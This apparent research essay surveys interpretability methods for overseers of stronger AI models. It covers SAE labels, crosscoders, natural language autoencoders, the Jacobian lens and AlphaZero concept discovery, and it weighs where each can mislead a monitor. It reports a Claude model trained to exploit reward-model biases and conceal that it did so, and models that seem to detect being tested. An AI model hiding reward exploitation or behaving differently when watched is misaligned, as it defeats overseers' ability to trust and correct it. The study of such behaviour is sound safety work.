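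SAE features have a similar problem. Tian and colleagues gave a language model passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature. Among the 1,347 features with good labels, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written passages didn't cause these failures, since human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that had activated it.

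One known cause is that a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers, so a "math" feature may not respond to algebra if the SAE also has an "algebra" feature. An overseer who uses a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm may therefore miss many harmful requests, even if the label accurately describes every case that sets off the alarm. Features in larger SAEs missed more. On average, features responded to 92 to 94 percent of the new passages in SAEs with 65,000 features, but only 85 to 87 percent in SAEs with a million.

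Finally, an SAE's features leave out part of the activation, called the reconstruction error. Earlier work had found that this error shrinks as SAEs get larger but seems to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict the error from the original activation, and it accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of the models they studied, the part that the formula couldn't predict stayed about the same size as SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was the same. If that continues, adding features will not remove it.

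This persistent part also seems to differ in kind from the rest. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it, the reconstructions were worse and the features less interpretable. But when they left it out, the model's next-word predictions got worse in proportion to the size of the part removed.

Recent SAEs still fail to capture a sizeable part of a model's activations. The usual measure is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.85 for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, which leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports 0.817 for a related method on two larger models.

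A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a high labelling rate even when its labels cover little of a particular activation. Suppose an SAE has ten features and nine have good labels, a labelling rate of 90 percent. Take an activation whose squared length, measured from the average activation, is 100. Three features are active, with strengths 8, 3 and 3. If their directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, they account for 64 + 9 + 9 = 82 of the 100, and no feature accounts for the other 18. If the unlabelled feature is one of the two weaker ones, the labelled features account for 64 + 9 = 73 percent of the squared length. If it is the strongest, they account for only 9 + 9 = 18 percent. The labelling rate is 90 percent in both cases because it counts every feature equally, however much of the activation that feature accounts for.

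Even the part of a network's activations that an SAE explains may not consist of the network's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by building artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time, and checking which directions SAEs recovered. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three closely matched only 3 directions. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 99.9 percent, so the failure isn't inevitable. But when some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in a real network, even that design recovered only 43 percent, and the others 7 to 9 percent. All four found almost only the most common directions. An SAE could therefore explain most of the variance in a strong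 model's activations and still miss a concept that the model uses once in a million words.

### Would any network get good labels?

A more basic objection to these scores is that a labeller trained on a great deal of human writing can find a familiar theme in almost any fifteen passages, and has only human words to describe it. Good labels might then reflect the labeller's expectations and the text it read, and have little to do with what the model learned.

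Heap and colleagues tested this by labelling features of networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. In the largest model, the label scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. In a control where each word had a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about the level of guessing, so the labeller couldn't produce a successful label for just any feature. To be labelled successfully, features needed some consistent connection to words, which even a random network preserves.

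Labels for random networks can be accurate because they describe patterns already in the text, so an accurate label doesn't show that a network has learned the concept it names. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activated each feature. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, but most features in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few.

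Korznikov and colleagues tested the objection by keeping the trained model and restricting the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The similar scores are less damaging than they seem, because training could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. That is a large turn in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. A stricter version randomly fixed which inputs each feature would respond to, and only about 30 percent of its features had labels scoring above 0.7.

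The restricted SAEs also did well on a test closer to pointing, in which researchers edit features to change what the model says. For example, they might replace the features active for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model says Paris is in Japan but still says its inhabitants speak French. The version with nearly random directions scored 0.73, and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, and don't conclude that SAEs have failed.

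Board games offer a stricter test, because experimenters can compare features with known facts about the position instead of a labeller's words. Heap and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. They also point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, although SAEs are designed for concepts that are. A concept that is active in most positions would incur a large sparsity penalty, so an SAE might split it up or fail to capture part of it. People choose the facts used for comparison, so this kind of test can't confirm a concept that only the machine has.

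Research groups disagree about whether SAEs are worth using. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results in practical tasks and said it had decided to give SAE research a lower priority (cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, still calls SAEs valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it.

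Anthropic's complaint is that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Researchers in its fellowship programme therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the answer is 88). The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model that compared the two kinds of SAE judged the averaged features the more complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. The averaged features were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74 percent correct against 95 percent for the ordinary ones. An overseer would probably rather know that the answer is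 wrong than which digits it contains, but such a summary can leave out details she needs to check the answer.

### Olah's curve

The features of stronger models might be easier or harder to label. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's conjecture that models would become less intelligible, then more, then less again as they grew more capable. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time.

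Very simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for example, is just a list of weights. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, and represent muddled versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and more like human ones. Olah had seen this in image recognition, where he found the network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less accurate AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they were about as capable as people. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

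Hubinger suspects that the last fall comes from assuming a human overseer. If AI systems helped the overseer, he thinks intelligibility might keep rising, or at least plateau at a high level. This makes the curve harder to test, because a fall could mean either that the concepts are out of reach or that the overseer needs better help.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks, starting roughly where Olah's example ended. The oldest was GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and the experimenters chose 84 units at random from each network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Networks that were more accurate, or whose decisions were more like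 people's, were no easier to interpret either.

If Olah was right about AlexNet, intelligibility had stopped rising by GoogLeNet, well before these networks matched people at understanding images in general. That is evidence against the middle of his curve, but it isn't strong. The experiment tested single units, and a larger network might store crisp concepts as directions across many units. The networks are also tiny by 2026 standards, and none of them handled language.

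A low score is hard to interpret because it could mean that a feature mixes unrelated things or that it represents a clear concept people don't know. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by letting people practise. With enough examples and feedback, a person might learn to recognise an unfamiliar concept, whereas a mix of unrelated things should remain hard to predict. Participants in the vision study couldn't practise this way because nobody saw the same unit twice in a session. The study therefore measured how many of a network's units people could make sense of after seeing eighteen images, and some of the rest may be learnable.

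Automatic label scores don't settle the question for language models. Heap and colleagues found that the scores rose with model size in both trained and random networks. Random networks don't acquire crisper concepts as they get bigger, so the rise in trained models doesn't by itself support Olah. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scores rise because larger models come with larger SAEs, whose features are more specific and so easier to recognise. A test of Olah's curve with labels would need to subtract the score of a random network of the same size.

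### Features that only one of two models has

A more direct approach is to compare a weaker and a stronger model and look for features that only the stronger one has. Researchers do this with a crosscoder, which is an SAE for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and has to rebuild them from a single list of features. Each feature has one direction in the first model and another in the second. If its direction in one model has almost no length, the feature belongs only to the other model.

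Training pushes a crosscoder towards shared features because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the error for each. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one that uses only some of its parts for each word. The crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular, and the paper concludes that the standard method overestimates how much models share. But perpendicular directions are only weak evidence that the concepts differ, because two networks can represent the same concept in different coordinates.

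Jiralerspong and Bricken address the bias by reserving some features for each model. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard design. It also generally raised more false alarms. They accept this because an auditor can discard false alarms later but can't investigate a difference the method missed.

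They then compared two real models of about the same size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with something like propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. The researchers also translated the direction for each of these two features into the other model with a separately trained linear formula, but it didn't have the same effect there.

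Their other pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, differs in size. The larger model had an exclusive feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the second feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. They hadn't known about this difference beforehand, so the method can find differences that nobody was looking for. These features pass the tests of description and pointing, but they reflect how the companies trained their models and don't explain why a larger model might be more capable.

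Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that a feature exclusive to one model may represent a concept that both have. Llama presumably represents the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but has no single direction that works as Qwen's does. The size of the exclusive set doesn't measure how much the models differ, because the researchers set it themselves by reserving 5 percent of the features. Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only some training runs.

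The shared features may be more useful to a weaker overseer. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They rebuilt it in Qwen from the shared features that most resembled it, and adding the new direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. If this also works between models of very different strength, an overseer could use a weaker model's direction for a concept to find that concept in a stronger model, without anyone describing it. The experiment doesn't test this, because both models had about 8 billion parameters.

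The search for exclusive features was also poorly suited to finding machine-only concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken picked out features whose automatic labels sounded concerning, and only then tested what those features did. They would probably have passed over any concept the labeller couldn't put into words. Someone looking for concepts that only a stronger model has could start with the features the pair set aside, and pick out those that clearly change the stronger model's behaviour but whose labels predict almost nothing.

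## Translating a model's internal state into sentences

Sentences can describe an unnamed idea better than a short label can, because they can explain it by combining familiar words, as a dictionary definition does. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to read a whole activation and describe it in prose. If these descriptions were accurate, an overseer could read them to follow a stronger model's internal state without first finding and labeling its features.

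### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method developed at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original, but it describes the activation in English prose instead of a list of feature strengths.

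The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation, which they insert into the prompt where a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the studied model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives only the verbalizer's text and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

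At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off passages of ordinary text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be thinking about at the cut to predict the next word. Claude gets the text but not the activation, so its answers are guesses, and they are mostly summaries of the passage. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guess.

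Joint training then stops using the guesses. The verbalizer describes an activation *h*, the reconstructor turns the description into *ĥ*, and the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² measures the difference between them. Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to reduce this error. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making descriptions that led to a small error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Without the warm start and the penalty, the two models might develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

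The researchers score the reconstructions by explained variance, the measure also used for SAEs, and call it the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. For example, if the average squared error is 0.24 and always guessing h̄ would give an error of 0.8, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The warm start typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. After joint training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

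Reading a model this way takes a lot of computation because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation. The researchers find it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an overseer has to choose which positions to examine.

### What the descriptions get right

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description. They ran both versions through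 the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

The experiment partly passes the test of pointing, since a person got the model to apply a concept by writing its name into a description. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting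 difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no number for it to copy.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the state influences the choice but could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer. They argue that the difference the researchers added carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty.

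Descriptions can also give an overseer a lead to follow up by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples, so they could check the explanation without having to trust the NLA.

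Many of the details in the descriptions are false, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare the NLA's claims with that text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but wrongly claimed that the passage mentioned a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". This is typical of an NLA's confabulations. Claims about a text's theme are true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims are at least related to the text. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements.

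That advice is reasonable for someone who wants to know roughly what a model is processing. It helps less if they must approve a plan whose safety depends on one detail. It may help least when the model has a concept that no human phrase captures, because a description that names the nearest familiar theme would look like a success.

### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

Joint training rewards a description if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation, a property Šekrst and Geld call sufficiency. An overseer needs faithfulness, which means that what the description says about the activation's role in the model is true. Joint training never checks the description against the facts.

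Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two parts, a list of words the state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the list alone. Suppose someone replaced the claim with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would fall only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, and a false claim worded much like the true one might not lower it at all. Changing the state inside the model and observing how its answers change could show which claim was right.

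An experiment from the summer of 2026 shows how far an NLA's reconstruction accuracy can diverge from the truth of its claims. The experimenters trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One NLA had the normal warm start. For another's warm start, they told Claude to write false statements about each passage. They then had a newer Claude model judge how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

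| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after joint training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99 percent of its claims were still false. Joint training also made the normal NLA better at reconstruction but less truthful.

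The experimenters suggest two ways false text could carry enough information. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word seems to matter a great deal. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with the last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the passage in a regular way. If passages about exercise always lead to false claims about exercise books, the reconstructor can learn that those claims indicate a passage about exercise.

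Joint training removes some errors. When Claude ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within the first eighth of joint training, presumably because it took up space without helping to distinguish activations. A false claim that varies with the text may help distinguish them, so joint training puts no pressure on the NLA to drop it.

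These results come from one small model, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more truthful. About 64 percent of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent of claims naming an entity and 24 percent of claims giving a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But the Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of the small NLAs, so an overseer choosing between NLAs by FVE could pick the less truthful one.

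*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) considers the problem from the perspective of an overseer, who usually wants to decide between rival accounts, such as whether a conversation concerned trademark or copyright. Denamganaï used an NLA's reconstructor as a stand-in for the overseer. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the test selected the account whose activation was closest to the real one. The reconstructor has two advantages over any human reader, because it trained alongside the verbalizer and its choices depend on the real activation.

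The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in each description while keeping at least 96 percent of the wording. Against these altered versions, the original won only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is compatible with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

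The test treats the verbalizer's original description as true, but many details in NLA descriptions are false, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. The result is still informative because training had selected the original wording for its effect on this reconstructor, yet changing a claim hardly affected the reconstructor's output. An overseer who has only the description has even less evidence for judging whether its claims are true.

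The reconstructor apparently gets its information from the ordinary meaning of the text, so a private code doesn't seem to be the cause. Having another model reword a description harmed the reconstruction only about 2 percent as much as swapping in the description of a different conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm. The reconstructor seems to use the meaning of the whole description, without depending much on any one claim.

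### Reading the activation or restating the input

An overseer can usually read the text that the model is processing, so a description that only restates it tells her nothing new. The warm start trains the verbalizer mostly on summaries, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. The verbalizer can't copy everything, because its descriptions are shorter than many of the texts. But the researchers say that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their quantitative tests, so good scores there don't show that an NLA adds anything. Denamganaï's comparisons have the same limit, since an overseer could check every claim in them by reading the conversation. Denamganaï points out that reading activations can only improve on reading the transcript when the transcript doesn't answer the question, such as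 what the model intends.

A transcript may not show whether a model suspects that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to describe 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged any transcript where a description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, as it should if the NLA was detecting the model's suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that the rate would change in the same way if the model's state only registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so this evidence can't settle which explanation is right.

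Better evidence comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that experimenters trained to keep a secret. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, the scoring systems favored it. An AI auditor then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the NLA didn't mention it.

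The NLA did more than restate the input, since a request for an omelette recipe doesn't mention Oxford. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had read the invented documents, so it may have drawn on its own memory of them as well as on the activation. The case also provides little evidence about weaker overseers, because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was much more capable than the model it investigated. The hidden idea was also easy for people to understand, since people had made it up.

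An activation oracle, a related tool, answers specific questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they already know the answer. An overseer can ask about whatever concerns her, but she has to think of the question first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model took its user for a Russian speaker. Simple rewordings of the questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 points. A question can also prompt a made-up answer, as when one oracle confidently explained an answer about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names.

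Both problems would be worse for a machine-only concept. The overseer can't ask about a concept she doesn't have, and nobody could supply the correct answers needed to train an oracle on it. So oracles seem better suited to checking whether a model is applying a concept the overseer already has.

### The words a model is ready to say

A verbalizer is a large language model, so it can infer or invent things that the activation doesn't contain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another paper on Claude models, describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that leaves much less room for invention. It uses a fixed calculation to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

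The calculation starts from small nudges. If a researcher slightly changes the activation at one layer, the activations in the final layer change a little too, both at the same position and at later ones. A table of derivatives called a Jacobian records how strongly each number in the final layer responds to each number in the earlier one. The lens averages these tables over many positions and a thousand prompts:

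J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. In any one prompt, a nudge may affect the output for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging brings out its general tendency to make the model say a certain word. The lens then converts an activation into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

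lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The model itself uses the table W_U to turn its final layer into scores for the next token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

As a toy example that omits the last two steps, suppose J_ℓ turns an activation (a, b) into (a + b, b), so (1, 2) becomes (3, 2). If the row of W_U for "spider" is (1, 1) and the row for "chair" is (1, −1), then "spider" scores 3 + 2 = 5 and "chair" scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the lens would list "spider" first.

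Each token gets its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in a model's internal representation at any layer.

This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers split the direction for a concept, such as a sport, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part carried only 6 or 7 percent of the direction's variance. When the model had picked an item from a category and was about to name it, the researchers swapped the inside part for that of another item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger outside part.

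The J-space also holds intermediate steps that a model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps changed the answer as intended 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. An overseer could read an unwritten step this way and test whether the model was using it. This combines description with pointing and is a stricter check than reconstruction, because if the reading were wrong, the swap would not change the answer as predicted.

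### What a model can do without its J-space

To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. But it became almost unable to answer two-step questions like the one about the spider, and its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it didn't have to hold the steps internally.

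The results fit global workspace theory, which holds that only a small part of the brain's activity is broadcast widely and that people can report and reason with only that part. The researchers note several structural differences between brains and language models and take no position on whether models have experiences.

For oversight, the more worrying finding is that models use information that isn't in the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires keeping track of how many characters the line has. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and it could report the length. In another test, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author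 in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage.

An overseer who relied on the lens would miss the line count even while the model was using it. But line length is an ordinary human concept, so humans can understand at least some concepts outside the J-space. Most of the SAE features outside the J-space appear to concern syntax and similar bookkeeping. It would be wrong to assume that the other 90 percent of the variance consists of concepts only machines have, though the lens can't rule out that some are there.

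The researchers state two limits of the lens that matter for machine-only concepts. First, the lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it may show a longer phrase only as a scatter of related words, although the researchers describe extensions for phrases. A machine-only concept has no token of its own, so the lens could at best show it as an odd combination of familiar words, which someone would still have to interpret. Second, the lens's output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to detect it.

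Even a clear reading may leave an overseer unable to follow the model's reasoning. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, and anyone who knows arithmetic can check each step. When Sonnet 4.5 reads the raw sequence of a protein, the lens shows words for the protein's biological function. These words give the model's conclusion but not the pattern that led to it, so even a biologist can't see from them why the sequence has that function. An overseer deciding whether to approve a drug based on the protein would know the model's conclusion but have no way to check it.

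### Can a smaller model read a larger one?

The verbalizers so far were copies of the model they described. If that model is stronger than any trusted one, overseers have to rely on a copy of an untrusted model to explain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a copy may report honestly even if the original would lie, because its training rewards it for encoding the activation fully. Overseers would still be more comfortable using a smaller model they already trusted, if it could explain the stronger model's activations.

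There is reason to expect that a weaker model couldn't translate a stronger model's internal state into sentences. A copy of the stronger model starts out with the same internal coordinates, while any other reader has to learn them first. Some researchers go further and argue that models have privileged access to their own states, and so can explain themselves better than any other model could.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reader in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They took the last activation from texts of up to 64 tokens, such as news items, tweets and scientific abstracts, and trained a reader to reconstruct the text from that activation alone. A small extra network converted the activation into a form the reader could use. In later rounds, the reader made eight attempts at each text, and training favoured attempts that preserved the gist, details, names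 and numbers. A separate model then answered questions using only the reconstructed text. The reconstruction's score, from 0 to 1, reflects how well those answers matched the original text.

The studied models were Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral-Small-24B, with 24 billion. The reader was either the studied model itself or Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion.

| Stage of training | Llama 8B read by itself | Llama 8B read by Qwen 4B | Mistral 24B read by itself | Mistral 24B read by Qwen 4B |
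|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the text only | 0.458 | 0.389 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| One round of preferences | 0.511 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.503 |
| Best version (four or five rounds) | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.587 | 0.638 |

Early in training, Llama and Mistral each read their own activations better than the small model could. After more training, the small model matched Llama and surpassed Mistral. This suggests that the early advantage came from familiarity with the activations' format, which another model can learn. An advantage inherent to self-reading should have lasted. A reader with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.520 on Mistral's activations, about the same as the best earlier method in which Mistral read its own activations (0.516).

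More training also had drawbacks. More than a third of the small reader's outputs for Llama consisted largely of repeated phrases. In a separate test on one-sentence clinical notes, where Llama read its own activations, the new method invented a patient's name in 10 percent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 percent for activation oracles and similar tools. It gave the right name in only 3 percent, so it mostly avoided inventing names by leaving them out. This is still an improvement for an overseer, who can notice a missing name but not a false one.

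The comparison leaves much of the case for privileged self-explanation untested. It measured how well a reader recovers a short text, but the claim that matters for oversight is that a model can explain its own answers better than others can. The small reader also had help from Qwen3-32B, which answered the questions and was larger than either model under study. Qwen3-4B has fewer parameters, but that doesn't make it less capable at every task.

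Most importantly, the small reader already had the concepts needed to express everything in the texts. A reader can reconstruct a news item about an awards ceremony if it has the concepts of awards and ceremonies. A harder test would take activations from a large model while it solved problems that the small reader can't, then check whether people who studied the reader's descriptions got better at solving those problems.

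## Teaching human experts concepts found in AlphaZero

The study of AlphaZero and the four chess grandmasters comes close to that test. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, an updated version of their 2023 preprint.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that its network represents many human chess concepts. Anyone looking for concepts that people lack therefore has to filter out the many they already have.

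### Finding a concept without a name for it

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these numbers to explore sequences of moves and replies. AlphaZero then plays the first move of the sequence the search rated best.

Schut and colleagues assume that one or more concepts explain why AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, so these concepts should be more strongly present in the chosen line than in a rejected one. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equal, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.

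Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected line. The researchers look for a direction v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here d is the number of entries in the activation, T is the length of the line of play, and v · z is the score for how strongly the concept is present. The first row of the formula pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps unnecessary information out of the concept. The second row requires the chosen line of play to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The researchers reverse this inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

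For example, suppose activations have three numbers and the lines are two moves long. After the first move, the chosen line has activation (2, 0, 1) and the rejected line has (1, 0, 1). After the second, they have (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The direction (1, 0, 0) scores the chosen line higher both times, by 2 to 1 and then by 3 to 1. It uses only the first number, so the concept is whatever that number tracks. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so this example assumes that the chosen line has to lead by at least 1.)

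The network's 19th layer, one of the two that the researchers searched, represents each position with 16,384 numbers, so a great many directions fit a single pair of chosen and rejected lines. The researchers narrow them down by adding rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves, but many of the directions they find still represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position.

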